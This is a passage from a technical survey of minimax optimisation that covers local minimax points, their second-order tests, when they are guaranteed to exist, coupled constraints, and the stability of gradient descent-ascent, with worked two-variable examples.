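Jin and colleagues call a point that meets the sufficient condition a strict local minimax point. If B is invertible, B ⪯ 0 already implies B ≺ 0, so the necessary and sufficient conditions differ only in whether S may have a zero eigenvalue. When S ⪰ 0 has a zero eigenvalue, second derivatives can't determine whether the point is a local minimax point. For example, −(x − y)² + x⁴ and −(x − y)² + x³ both have A = B = −2, C = 2 and S = 0 at the origin. In both games the max-player's best response near the origin is y = x, so the min-player minimizes x⁴ in the first and x³ in the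 second. The origin is therefore a local minimax point only in the first game.

Zhang and colleagues state the general rule behind this example. If B is invertible, the equation ∂f/∂y = 0 determines y as a function r(x) near x\*. Then (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point exactly when ∂f/∂y = 0 and B ≺ 0 there and x\* is a local minimum of f(x, r(x)). By this rule, every point on the line x + y = π/2 is a local minimax point of sin(x + y). The second-order test is inconclusive on this line, because A = B = C = −1 and so S = 0. But r(x) = π/2 − x, so f(x, r(x)) = 1 for every x, and a constant function has a local minimum everywhere.

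If B is singular, the test yields only the necessary condition B ⪯ 0, and finer tests are needed. Dropping the max-player's term and requiring A ⪰ 0 would wrongly exclude some local minimax points. For example, the origin is a local minimax point of −x² + xy³, even though A = −2 and B = C = 0 there.

### How the cross term rescues a local maximum

For f = −x² + 5xy − y² the blocks at the origin are A = −2, B = −2 and C = 5, so

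S = −2 − 5·(−2)⁻¹·5 = −2 + 12.5 = 10.5.

The origin is a strict local minimax point, although x = 0 is a local maximum of f(x, 0). GDA with equal step sizes still spirals away from it.

If the min-player moves to x = 0.1 and the max-player stays at 0, the payoff drops to −0.01. But the move also raises the slope of f in y at y = 0 from zero to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The max-player can then increase y to 0.25, where its own curvature brings the slope back to zero. This raises the payoff by 0.0625 to 0.0525, so the min-player is worse off than before it moved. In general, a move to x lowers the payoff by x² through the min-player's own curvature and raises it by 6.25x² through the max-player's response, so making the move smaller does not help the min-player.

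The test depends on the size of C but not its sign, because the max-player can climb a slope in either direction. It also depends on the curvature B, because a flatter payoff lets the max-player climb further. When x and y are single numbers and b < 0, the origin of ½ax² + cxy + ½by² is a strict local minimax point exactly when c² > ab. With a = b = −2, this means |c| > 2. At c = 1, S = −1.5, and the max-player's best answer to x = 0.1 is y = 0.05. The payoff is then −0.0075, which is lower than the 0 at the origin, so the min-player gains by moving.

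With several coordinates there is a limit to how much the max-player can rescue. Take

f = −x₁² − x₂² + 5(x₁ + x₂)y − y².

The max-player's slope depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂. If the min-player moves to (t, −t), the sum stays at zero, the best answer is y = 0, and the payoff falls to −2t². The origin is therefore not a local minimax point, however large we make the 5. More generally, if A has negative curvature in more independent directions than the max-player has coordinates, some combination of those directions leaves the max-player's slope unchanged to first order, so the point cannot be a local minimax point, at least when B ≺ 0. The definition of a local minimax point is much easier to satisfy than that of a local Nash equilibrium, but a min-player with many more parameters than its opponent can still lower the payoff by moving away from a point with negative curvature in enough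 directions.

### Local Nash equilibria among the local minimax points

Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point. If h(δ) = 0 for every δ, the ball around y\* contains only y\*, and the definition reduces to that of a local Nash equilibrium. A positive radius such as h(δ) = δ also works, since a larger ball can't lower the maximum over y. The running example shows that the converse is false.

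The second-order conditions also show that every strict local Nash equilibrium is a strict local minimax point. If B ≺ 0, then −CB⁻¹Cᵀ ⪰ 0, because the max-player's best response can't lower the payoff. So S = A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ ⪰ A, and A ≻ 0 implies S ≻ 0.

Zhang and colleagues show that a local minimax point is a local Nash equilibrium exactly when it is *uniformly* local minimax, meaning that a single neighbourhood of x\* works for all the radii ε in some sequence that shrinks to zero. Every local Nash equilibrium has this property, since f(x, y\*) ≥ f(x\*, y\*) on a fixed neighbourhood and g_ε(x) ≥ f(x, y\*) for every ε. Conversely, suppose one neighbourhood works for the whole sequence, and fix any x in it. If f is continuous, g_ε(x) approaches f(x, y\*) as ε shrinks to zero, so f(x, y\*) ≥ f(x\*, y\*) and the min-player cannot gain even if the max-player stays at y\*.

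The origin of the running example is not uniform, because the interval |x| ≤ 4.79ε shrinks to zero length as ε goes to 0. At a non-uniform point, the min-player's move must be small relative to the distance the max-player can move in response, whereas at a local Nash equilibrium it only has to be small.

The converse needs slightly less than continuity. It needs f to be upper semi-continuous in y, which means that f(x, y) must not jump upwards as y leaves a point. Zhang and colleagues show that the converse can fail without this condition. Let f = −x² if y = 0 and f = x² for every other y. If the max-player stays at y = 0, the min-player gains by moving away from x = 0, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the max-player can cancel the gain with an arbitrarily small move, so g_ε(x) = x² for every ε > 0 and the origin is uniformly local minimax.

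A point that is both local minimax and local maximin is a local Nash equilibrium, but a game can have points of both kinds and no local Nash equilibrium. One example is sin(x + y), which has local minimax points with payoff 1 on the line x + y = π/2 and, by symmetry, local maximin points with payoff −1 on the line x + y = −π/2. Zhang and colleagues prove that a quadratic game on the whole space with points of both kinds does have a local Nash equilibrium, because a local minimax point requires B ⪯ 0, a local maximin point requires A ⪰ 0, and the two conditions together guarantee one.

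Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an interior point of a convex-concave game, being a local minimax point, being stationary and being a global Nash equilibrium are equivalent.

### Evtushenko's earlier definition

Yurii Evtushenko proposed a similar notion in 1974. As Jin and colleagues state it, a point qualifies if it is a global minimax point of the game restricted to some neighbourhood W of that point. W need not be small, and the restricted game can have several peaks in y.

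Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, for x in [−1, 1] and y in [−2π, 2π].

At x = 0 the max-player has two best responses, y = π and y = −π, each with payoff 1. Increasing x raises the peak near π and lowers the peak near −π, and decreasing x does the reverse. Either way the max-player can get at least 1 + 0.2π|x|, so x = 0 is the min-player's best choice and (0, −π) is a global minimax point. It therefore satisfies Evtushenko's definition with W equal to the whole domain.

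If the strategies y > 0 are removed, the payoff near (0, −π) stays the same, but the min-player can now lower it by increasing x, so (0, −π) is no longer a global minimax point. It was one only because of a peak at distance 2π. The x-gradient at (0, −π) is −0.2π, so the point is not stationary. Adding −0.03x² to the payoff, with all the original strategies allowed, gives an example that also fails the second-order condition. There (0, −π) is still a global minimax point, but A = −0.06, B = −1 and C = 0.2, so S = −0.02.

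Every local minimax point satisfies Evtushenko's definition, because it is a global minimax point of a small enough box around itself. Evtushenko's definition requires this for only one neighbourhood, which can be any size, whereas the definition of a local minimax point requires it for boxes that shrink to the point.

### Differential Stackelberg equilibria

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, developed a similar definition at the same time as Jin and colleagues. They consider a leader with cost f₁(x, y) and a follower with cost f₂(x, y), which need not sum to zero. The follower's response r(x) solves ∂f₂/∂y = 0. The pair (x\*, r(x\*)) is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if f₁(x, r(x)), the leader's cost when the follower plays r(x), has zero gradient and a positive definite Hessian at x\*.

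In a zero-sum game with B ≺ 0, the follower's response r has derivative −B⁻¹Cᵀ at x\*, and the Hessian of f(x, r(x)) there is the Schur complement S. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium is then equivalent to a strict local minimax point. The 2019 definition leaves the follower's second-order condition implicit, while Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, include B ≺ 0 in the definition.

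Each approach covers cases that the other misses. The Stackelberg version applies when the players have separate costs. Fiez and colleagues point out that this is common in adversarial learning, where regularisation terms and practical fixes change one player's objective. The generator's alternative cost in GAN training is an example. Jin and colleagues' version applies when B is singular and the response r may not exist or may not be differentiable.

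The importance of the singular case is debatable. Fiez and Ratliff note that in almost all zero-sum games, in a formal sense, every local Stackelberg equilibrium is a differential one. But "almost all" refers to the space of all smooth payoffs, and payoffs built from neural networks are a special part of that space. Zhang and colleagues remark that singular B may well occur in applications, so it seems unwise to dismiss the case because of the "almost all" result.

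### Papers that use "local min-max" for something else

Papers define "local min-max" differently, which can mislead readers who compare their theorems. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, define a "local min-max" point by the inequalities of a local Nash equilibrium, and a footnote gives "local saddle" as the usual name. They prove that GDA with equal, sufficiently small step sizes is stable at every such point that satisfies the strict second-order conditions. This theorem covers strict local Nash equilibria but does not extend to every strict local minimax point, as the running example shows.

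Papers on computational complexity use the phrase more loosely still. Daskalakis and colleagues study "(ε, δ)-local min-max equilibria", where neither player can gain more than about ε by moving alone a distance of at most δ. They prove that these exist when δ < √(2ε/L), where L bounds how fast the gradient of f can change. In that range, a move of length δ from a stationary point changes the payoff by at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε. Every interior stationary point therefore qualifies, whatever its curvature, including the origin of −x² + y², where either player would gain by leaving.

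*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) also describes "local min-max points" as points where both players are at a local optimum. But its formal condition requires only that neither player can gain more than ε to first order, so these points are approximate fixed points of GDA.

| Source | Term | Meaning in the terms used here |
| --- | --- | --- |
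| Zhang and colleagues | Local saddle point | Local Nash equilibrium |
| Daskalakis and Panageas | Local min-max point | Local Nash equilibrium |
| Fiez and colleagues | Differential Stackelberg equilibrium | Strict local minimax point, if the game is zero-sum and B ≺ 0 |
| Fiez and Ratliff | Strict local minmax equilibrium | Strict local minimax point |
| *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* | Local minimax point | Local minimax point |
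| Daskalakis and colleagues | (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium | Approximately stationary point, for small δ |
| Bernasconi and Castiglioni | Local min-max point | Approximately stationary point |

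## When local minimax points are guaranteed to exist

In ordinary minimisation, a global minimum is always a local minimum, so a continuous function on a compact set always has a local minimum. A continuous game on compact sets also always has a global minimax point, but Jin and colleagues show that it may have no local minimax point.

The two notions differ in which function x\* minimises. At a global minimax point, x\* minimises φ, the worst case over all of Y, whereas at a local minimax point it minimises g_ε, the worst case over a small ball around y\*. If y\* is a best response to x\*, the two functions agree at x\*. Everywhere else g_ε(x) ≤ φ(x), because the max-player has fewer choices. So x\* can minimise φ even when g_ε is below φ(x\*) at nearby points.

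### Two peaks that trade places

The game f = 0.2xy − cos y, with x in [−1, 1] and y in [−2π, 2π], served earlier as a counterexample to Evtushenko's definition. Its global minimax points, (0, π) and (0, −π), are not stationary, and the shape of φ shows why. The payoff's two interior peaks in y lie at π + a and −π + a, where a = arcsin(0.2x). Their heights are

M₊(x) = cos a + 0.2x(a + π) and M₋(x) = cos a + 0.2x(a − π).

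φ is the larger of the two. The branches cross at x = 0 with slopes 0.2π and −0.2π, so the minimum of φ is a kink.

If the min-player moves from (0, π) to x = −0.1 and the max-player stays on the nearby peak, the payoff falls from 1 to about 0.94. The max-player can get 1.06 only by jumping to the other peak, about 2π away, which a local definition does not allow.

The box does contain two local minimax points, both on its edge. In the interior, both gradients vanish only at the origin, where B = 1 and y = 0 is a trough. At an edge the first-order condition is weaker. Zhang and colleagues show that if X and Y are closed and convex, a local minimax point satisfies

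∂f/∂x · (x − x\*) ≥ 0 ≥ ∂f/∂y · (y − y\*) for every x in X and y in Y.

The first-order condition only has to hold for moves that stay in the domain. If x\* lies strictly between −1 and 1, the condition requires 0.2y\* = 0, which gives the origin again. At x\* = −1 the min-player can only increase x, so the condition becomes y\* ≥ 0. The only local maximum of f(−1, ·) with y ≥ 0 is at y ≈ 2.94, so (−1, 2.94) is a local minimax point, and by symmetry so is (1, −2.94).

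These points are poor solutions of the original problem. The payoff at (−1, 2.94) is about 0.39, but a max-player who can use the whole interval can respond to x = −1 with y ≈ −3.34 and get 1.65. That is the maximum of φ, so the only local minimax points are at the two worst choices of x for the min-player. If x and y range over the whole plane, there is no boundary and the game has no local minimax point, although (0, π) and (0, −π) are still global minimax points.

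### Games with no local minimax point

Jin and colleagues also give an example on a compact domain, f = y² − 2xy with x and y in [−1, 1]. Here f is convex in y, so the max-player's local maxima can only be at y = ±1.

- At y = 1 the payoff is 1 − 2x, so the min-player wants to increase x. It can always do so, because y = 1 is a local maximum only when x < 1. At x = 1 the payoff is (y − 1)² − 1, and y = 1 is its lowest point.
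- At y = −1 the payoff is 1 + 2x, so the min-player wants to decrease x. It can always do so here too, because y = −1 is a local maximum only when x > −1.

The max-player's best nearby response is to stay at the end of the interval, so no point is a local minimax point. The global minimax points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), because φ(x) = 1 + 2|x|.

This example relies on the edges of the square, but Zhang and colleagues give one on the whole plane:

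f = −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy.

This is the quartic game from the discussion of Nash equilibria, with the players swapped. The global minimax points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), with payoff 1/4. The only stationary point is the origin. B = 1 there, so y = 0 is not a local maximum and the game has no local minimax point.

The game still has no local minimax points if we add any smooth function whose first derivative in x stays below 0.1 in size and whose second derivative in y stays below 0.5 in size. At a stationary point of the new game |y| < 0.1, so the second derivative in y is still at least 1 − 0.03 − 0.5 = 0.47. Games without local minimax points are therefore not rare accidents, and neither are games without local Nash equilibria.

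### A condition that makes global minimax points local

In both examples on bounded domains, the max-player's best response jumps when x moves. Jin and colleagues' Theorem 23 rules out such jumps. A function is strongly concave if its second-derivative matrix is at most −μI for some μ > 0, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction.

**Theorem.** Let f be twice continuously differentiable. Suppose that for every x,

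1. every local maximum of f(x, ·) is a global maximum, and
2. f(x, ·) is strongly concave near each of its local maxima.

Then every global minimax point is a local minimax point.

The proof follows the max-player's peak as x moves. Let (x\*, y\*) be a global minimax point with y\* in the interior of Y.

1. Since y\* maximises f(x\*, ·), the y-gradient vanishes at (x\*, y\*), and hypothesis 2 gives B ≺ 0.
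2. By the implicit function theorem, each x near x\* has exactly one point r(x) near y\* where the y-gradient vanishes. The second derivative in y is still negative definite there, so r(x) is a local maximum of f(x, ·). To first order, r(x) = y\* − B⁻¹Cᵀ(x − x\*). If x moves by at most δ and δ is small, r(x) therefore stays within h(δ) = (‖B⁻¹Cᵀ‖ + 1)δ of y\*.
3. By hypothesis 1, r(x) is a global maximum, so f(x, r(x)) = φ(x).
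4. Since x\* minimises φ, φ(x) ≥ φ(x\*) = f(x\*, y\*). The max-player can therefore answer any small move of x within distance h(δ) and get at least f(x\*, y\*).

This proves the right-hand inequality in the definition of a local minimax point. The left-hand inequality holds because y\* is a global best response to x\*.

Strong concavity ensures that the peak still exists after a small change in x and moves only slightly. The hypothesis on local maxima ensures that no other peak becomes higher. The proof uses both properties only for x near x\*, and it works under any conditions that give every x near x\* a best response near y\*.

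The game sin(x + y) satisfies both hypotheses, because for each x every local maximum in y has payoff 1 and second derivative −1. Since φ(x) = 1 for every x, every point with x + y = π/2 + 2πk is a global minimax point, and by the theorem also a local minimax point.

### What goes wrong without each hypothesis

The game 0.2xy − cos y violates the first hypothesis. Its payoff is strongly concave in y at the interior peaks, with second derivative at most −0.98, but the peaks have different heights whenever x ≠ 0. The quartic game violates the first hypothesis in the same way. The game y² − 2xy violates both hypotheses, since its payoff is convex in y and the two ends of the interval give different payoffs unless x = 0.

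Zhang and colleagues' example f = x³y, on the whole plane, breaks only strong concavity. At x = 0 the payoff is zero for every y, so every y is a global maximum, and for other x there is no maximum in y at all. The point (0, 1) is stationary, because the gradients are 3x²y and x³. It is also a global minimax point, because φ is infinite for every x except 0. But if the max-player stays within ε of y = 1, its best payoff is

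g_ε(x) = (1 + ε)x³ for x ≥ 0 and (1 − ε)x³ for x ≤ 0.

For ε < 1 this is negative when x < 0, so the min-player gains by moving slightly left, and (0, 1) is not a local minimax point. Zhang and colleagues built the example from the bilinear game xy by replacing x with x³. Relabelling the min-player's choices in this way cannot change which points are local or global minimax points, but it flattens the payoff at x = 0, which makes (0, 1) stationary. The origin is a local minimax point of both games.

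| Game | Global minimax points | Local minimax points | Hypothesis that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sin(x + y), plane | x + y = π/2 + 2πk | The same | None |
| 0.2xy − cos y, box | (0, π), (0, −π) | About (−1, 2.94), (1, −2.94) | Equal peaks |
| y² − 2xy, square | (0, 1), (0, −1) | None | Both |
| −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy, plane | (0, 1), (0, −1) | None | Equal peaks |
| x³y, plane | (0, y) for every y | (0, 0) | Strong concavity |

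The hypotheses are sufficient but not necessary. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, take an example from fair classification, where the aim is to minimise the largest loss over several categories. The max-player chooses weights on the categories, and the payoff is the weighted average loss. With two categories whose losses are x − x³ and −x³, and weight y in [0, 1] on the first, the payoff is xy − x³. This is linear in y, so it is never strongly concave in y, but the origin is still a local minimax point. If x < 0, the payoff at y = 0 is positive. If x > 0, the max-player can choose y = δ and get x(δ − x²), which is non-negative when x ≤ δ ≤ 1. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the payoff at y = 0 is −x³, which decreases in x.

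### How often the hypotheses hold

Jin and colleagues write that earlier work established these properties in several machine learning problems, and cite results on low-rank matrix problems. Those results show that every local optimum is global. Strong concavity is more doubtful, because a matrix of rank two or more has a continuous family of equivalent factorisations. Moving along the family leaves the objective unchanged, so the curvature is zero in that direction. Neural networks with rectified linear units have the same problem, since scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down can leave the output unchanged. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover a GAN whose discriminator is such a network.

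In adversarial training, the max-player chooses an image alteration instead of weights. The hypothesis on local maxima looks roughly right there, given how tightly the losses clustered in Mądry and colleagues' experiment. The theorem requires the local maxima to have equal values, but the proof still gives a weaker guarantee when the values are only similar. If every local maximum is within κ of the global one, step 3 gives f(x, r(x)) ≥ φ(x) − κ, so the min-player can gain at most κ by a small move. This guarantee is useful if κ is small. The experiment supports a small κ only for the classifiers and images tested, not for every nearby x.

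The radius h(δ) in the proof is proportional to δ, so the points the theorem provides are always calm. This is relevant to the algorithm in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, which converges almost surely to a calm local minimax point from any non-stationary start. The guarantee assumes bounded second derivatives, a nonsingular Hessian at every stationary point, and the existence of at least one calm local minimax point. On the whole plane, 0.2xy − cos y satisfies the first two assumptions and has a global minimax point, but it has no local minimax point. The theorem gives one way to check the third assumption.

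### A global minimax point must exist first

The theorem guarantees a local minimax point only if the game has a global one. For example, the game −x² + xy − y² is strongly concave in y, with a single maximum at y = x/2 for each x. But φ(x) = −¾x² has no local or global minimum on the real line, so the game has no local or global minimax point.

Restricting the same game to a compact domain gives it a global minimax point. If x and y must lie in [−1, 1], the global minimax points are (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2), and both are also local minimax points. The min-player would do better by moving x further from 0, but the boundary prevents it. The points that an existence result guarantees on a compact domain can therefore depend on where the boundary was placed.

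A compact Y also has a boundary, and step 1 of the proof needs y\* to be in the interior. If Y is convex, strong concavity is enough at the boundary too, because the maximiser over Y near y\* is still unique and moves by at most (L/μ)δ when x moves by δ, where L bounds the mixed second derivatives near the point. The rest of the proof is unchanged. Strong concavity in y over a convex Y is the simplest case of the theorem, because f(x, ·) then has only one local maximum. So a local minimax point exists if X is compact, Y is compact and convex, and f is strongly concave in y. Neither X nor f(·, y) needs to be convex.

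*A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) uses compactness to show that when random samples determine the strategy sets, a global minimax point exists for each collection of samples, even if the sets are nonconvex. This point need not be unique or remain a minimax point when samples are added, so its existence does not guarantee a stable solution.

### Convex-concave games

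Zhang and colleagues show that local minimax points and Nash equilibria of convex-concave games also coincide on the boundary of convex domains. If (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point, then by the first-order condition f(·, y\*) does not decrease to first order in any direction that X permits. Since f(·, y\*) is convex, it has a global minimum at x\*. Likewise, f(x\*, ·) is concave and has a global maximum at y\*. The point is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

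On compact convex sets, Sion's theorem gives a Nash equilibrium, and therefore a local minimax point, without requiring strong concavity. A global minimax point can still fail to be a local one, as in matching pennies.

### Quadratic games

Quadratic games on the whole space behave almost as well, without any convexity assumption. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a game has a local minimax point exactly when it has a global one, and that the local minimax points are exactly the stationary global ones. For f = ½ax² + cxy + ½by², φ gives the full list:

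| Parameters | φ(x) | Global minimax points | Local minimax points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b < 0, c² > ab | Positive multiple of x² | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| b < 0, c² = ab | 0 | The line y = −cx/b | The same line |
| b < 0, c² < ab | Negative multiple of x² | None | None |
| b = 0, c ≠ 0 | 0 at x = 0, otherwise +∞ | (0, y) for every y | (0, 0) |
| b = c = 0, a ≥ 0 | ½ax² | All minimisers of ½ax², with any y | The same points |
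| b = c = 0, a < 0 | ½ax² | None | None |
| b > 0 | +∞ | None | None |

The fourth row holds for every a, however negative. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* gives the example −x² + 2xy. If the min-player moves to x, the max-player can answer with y = x/2, which brings the payoff back to 0.

For vectors, the game has a minimax point if and only if three conditions hold:

- **Concavity in y.** B ⪯ 0, since otherwise the max-player can make the payoff infinite for every x.
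- **Curvature after the response.** uᵀ(A − CB†Cᵀ)u ≥ 0 for every u such that Cᵀu lies in the range of B. Here B† is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts B on its range and is zero on its null space.
- **Stationarity.** The game has at least one stationary point. This is automatic if f has no linear terms.

The second condition leaves out some directions u because moving along them gives the max-player a slope in a direction where the payoff has no curvature. The max-player can then raise the payoff without limit, so the min-player never wants to move that way. When the conditions hold, f is concave in y for each x, and φ is convex even if f is not convex in x, which Zhang and colleagues describe as hidden convexity.

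### Why quadratic examples mislead

Papers on nonconvex-nonconcave games often use unconstrained quadratics as test cases. Zhang and colleagues warn that these are unrepresentative, especially on questions of existence, because several facts about them fail for smooth games in general:

- **A global minimax point implies a local one.** The quartic game −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy has two global minimax points and no local one.
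- **A local minimax point implies a global one.** The game x³ − x − y² has a local minimax point at (1/√3, 0), but φ(x) = x³ − x has no lower bound.
- **A stationary global minimax point is local.** The point (0, 1) of x³y is stationary and global but not local.

The warning does not apply to the second-order test, which concerns only the curvature at one point. Existence depends on the whole payoff, because a suitable stationary point could lie anywhere in the domain. A quadratic has the same second derivatives everywhere, so it can't have two peaks in y that switch which is higher as x changes.

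### Constraints that link the players

In the games above, the max-player's options do not depend on x. Ma and Ye study games in which the max-player must choose from a set Y(x) that depends on x, for example because an attacker and a defender share the capacity of a network. They define a local minimax point in the usual way, except that the max-player's response must lie in Y(x). Their definition requires Y(x) to contain points near y\* for every x near x\*.

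When the players' constraints are coupled, moving first can be better than moving second. Suppose the min-player takes an amount x ≥ 0 of a shared resource and the max-player takes y ≥ 0, with x + y ≤ 1 and payoff f = y. Whoever leads takes the whole resource, so the payoff is 0 if the min-player leads and 1 if the max-player leads. Thus max min f = 1 > 0 = min max f, whereas without coupling max min f ≤ min max f. *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (2021) shows that linear coupling constraints can violate the usual inequality. Such constraints also make the problem NP-hard, even for payoffs that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y.

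Coupling can also separate local from global solutions in convex-concave games. Take f = y + 0.1x with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 − |x|, which amounts to two linear constraints. The best answer is y = 1 − |x|, so

φ(x) = 1 − |x| + 0.1x.

This has two local minima, φ(−1) = −0.1 and φ(1) = 0.1. Both (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are local minimax points, but only the first is global. Adding 0.1(x² − y²) makes the payoff strongly convex-concave but does not remove either minimum. If the constraints do not link the players and f is convex in x, then φ is a maximum of convex functions and therefore convex, so all its local minima are global. *A single loop method for quadratic minmax optimization* (2026) points this out for quadratic problems.

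The proof of Theorem 23 carries over to coupled constraints if the best responses do not jump. Specifically, a global minimax point (x\*, y\*) is also a local one if every x near x\* has a best response in Y(x) that approaches y\* as x approaches x\*. *A single loop method for quadratic minmax optimization* uses a similar condition, called inner semicontinuity. It rewrites the game as a single minimisation problem, and under this condition a local solution of that problem yields a local solution of the min-player's problem.

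To find candidates, Ma and Ye derive a first-order test with multipliers. In the example, let p ≥ 0 be the multiplier for x ≤ 1 and q ≥ 0 the multiplier for the shared constraint x + y ≤ 1. At (1, 0) the test requires 1 − q = 0 from the y-derivative and 0.1 + p − q = 0 from the x-derivative, so q = 1 and p = 0.9. Both multipliers are non-negative, so (1, 0) passes. The x-gradient of the payoff is 0.1 there, so the min-player could lower the payoff by decreasing x if y stayed fixed. But each unit decrease in x lets the max-player increase y by one unit, so the payoff rises by 0.9 instead of falling by 0.1.

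## Which points gradient descent-ascent settles at when the step-size ratio is fixed

Whether a point is a local Nash equilibrium or a local minimax point depends only on the payoff f, but the set of points where GDA settles also depends on the ratio γ. For any fixed γ, this set contains every strict local Nash equilibrium, but it can leave out strict local minimax points and include points that are not local solutions for either order of play.

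### Fixed points and linear stability

The vector z = (x, y) contains both players' variables. A fixed point of an algorithm is a point z\* that one update leaves unchanged. The fixed points of GDA are the stationary points of f for any η and γ, so the step sizes only affect whether GDA returns to such a point after a disturbance.

Close to a fixed point z\*, the GDA update is almost linear. It takes a small displacement d from z\* to approximately Md, where M is the Jacobian of the update, the matrix of its first derivatives. Each further update multiplies by M again. If every eigenvalue of M has absolute value below 1, small displacements die out and GDA converges to z\* from every nearby start, so z\* is linearly stable. If some eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, displacements in some direction grow and z\* is linearly unstable. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the linear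 approximation is not enough to determine whether z\* is stable.

### The eigenvalue test

For a displacement u in x and v in y, the two gradients are approximately Au + Cv and Cᵀu + Bv. GDA subtracts η times the first from x and adds γη times the second to y. The Jacobian of the update is therefore M = I + ηJ, where I is the identity matrix and

J = (−A −C; γCᵀ γB).

If λ is an eigenvalue of J, then 1 + ηλ is an eigenvalue of M, and

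|1 + ηλ|² = 1 + 2η Re λ + η²|λ|²,

where Re λ is the real part of λ. This is below 1 exactly when

η < −2 Re λ / |λ|².

If Re λ is zero or positive, no positive step size satisfies the bound. So a stationary point is stable under GDA with small steps exactly when every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part. Jin and colleagues state the same test for the limit η → 0, with J divided by γ.

The upper bound on the step size depends on the mixed block C. The game x² + cxy − y² has a strict local Nash equilibrium at the origin for every c. At γ = 1, the eigenvalues of J are −2 ± ic, so the origin is stable when η < 4/(4 + c²). This bound is 1 when c = 0 and about 0.000004 when c = 1,000.

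### Where the rotation comes from

Gradient descent on a single function has the Jacobian I − η × (Hessian). The Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real, and displacements grow or shrink along fixed directions. GDA reverses the sign of the max-player's row, so the off-diagonal blocks of J are −C and γCᵀ. Unless C = 0, J is not symmetric and can have complex eigenvalues.

If c > 0 and we ignore the players' own curvatures, the pair (x, y) circles the origin. When y is positive, the min-player lowers x. Once x is negative, the max-player lowers y, and once y is negative, the min-player raises x again.

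For the family f = ½ax² + cxy + ½by², J = (−a −c; γc γb) and its eigenvalues are

λ = ½(γb − a) ± ½√((a + γb)² − 4γc²).

The eigenvalues are complex when |a + γb| < 2√γ·|c|, and both then have real part ½(γb − a). This is the average of −a and γb, the rates at which x and y would each grow alone. The rotation keeps turning a displacement in x into one in y and back, so only the average determines stability. Gradient descent-ascent can therefore settle at a point that one player would leave if it moved alone, as long as the other player's variable contracts faster than the first player's grows.

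### Almost no run ends at an unstable point

Daskalakis and Panageas prove that GDA with equal step sizes avoids unstable fixed points. Suppose that f is twice differentiable on the whole space, that its gradient is Lipschitz with constant L (it changes by at most L times the distance moved), and that the step size is below 1/L. Then the set of starting points from which GDA converges to a linearly unstable fixed point has measure zero. A run that starts at random, from any distribution with a density, ends at such a point with probability zero. The argument has three steps:

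1. The matrix J is the Hessian with the signs of some rows reversed, so it stretches no vector by more than a factor L. With η < 1/L, the matrix I + ηJ cannot send a nonzero vector to zero. The update is therefore locally invertible everywhere.
2. By the centre-stable manifold theorem, a standard result on dynamical systems, the points near an unstable fixed point whose runs stay near it forever lie on a surface of lower dimension, which has zero volume.
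3. A run that converges to the fixed point must reach this surface after finitely many updates. Since the update is locally invertible, the points that reach a set of zero volume after k updates also have zero volume, and so does their union over all k.

The theorem also covers fixed points that are not isolated, such as those on the lines of stationary points of sin(x + y). Jin and colleagues state the theorem for γ > 1, with the larger step size γη at most 1/L.

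The theorem describes where GDA can converge but does not guarantee that it converges, and a run may diverge or cycle. The theorem's use is also limited because many payoffs have no finite gradient Lipschitz constant L on the whole space. One example is the quartic game x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, whose gradient changes ever faster as x grows.

### Strict local Nash equilibria are stable at every ratio

Suppose that A ≻ 0 and B ≺ 0 at a stationary point. Jin and colleagues generalise a proof by Daskalakis and Panageas to show that the point is stable for every γ. First change the units of y by writing y = √γ·ŷ. This does not affect the eigenvalues, and it turns J into

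Ĵ = (−A −√γC; √γCᵀ γB) = P + Q,

where P = (−A 0; 0 γB) is symmetric and negative definite, and Q = (0 −√γC; √γCᵀ 0) is antisymmetric, which means that Qᵀ = −Q.

Let λ be an eigenvalue of Ĵ, with an eigenvector p + iq of length 1, where p and q are real. Then

Re λ = pᵀĴp + qᵀĴq = (pᵀPp + qᵀPq) + (pᵀQp + qᵀQq).

Since Q is antisymmetric, pᵀQp = 0, because this number equals its own transpose, which is −pᵀQp. Only the terms with P remain, and they are negative. So Re λ < 0 for every eigenvalue λ, and the point is stable.

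The mixed block C drops out of the real part. It can make GDA rotate arbitrarily fast, which may require very small steps, but it cannot destabilise a strict local Nash equilibrium if the steps are small enough.

If a local Nash equilibrium is not strict, P is only negative semidefinite, and the argument gives only Re λ ≤ 0. Daskalakis and Panageas therefore also assume that no eigenvalue has real part zero. The bilinear game xy violates this assumption, and GDA spirals away from the origin in that game.

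### The two-variable family

A real 2 × 2 matrix has two eigenvalues with negative real part exactly when its trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is negative and its determinant is positive. For the family, the trace of J is γb − a and the determinant is γ(c² − ab). GDA is therefore stable at the origin exactly when

b < a/γ and ab < c².

The second-order tests from earlier sections give the other conditions:

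- strict local Nash equilibrium: a > 0 > b
- strict local minimax point: b < 0 and ab < c²
- strict local maximin point: a > 0 and ab < c²

Local Nash equilibria, local minimax points and stable fixed points of GDA all satisfy ab < c². For local Nash equilibria, this follows from a > 0 > b. The tests for GDA stability and local minimax points differ only in the upper bound on b, which is a/γ for GDA and 0 for minimax. The table combines these conditions and leaves out the borderline games where a, b or c² − ab is zero.

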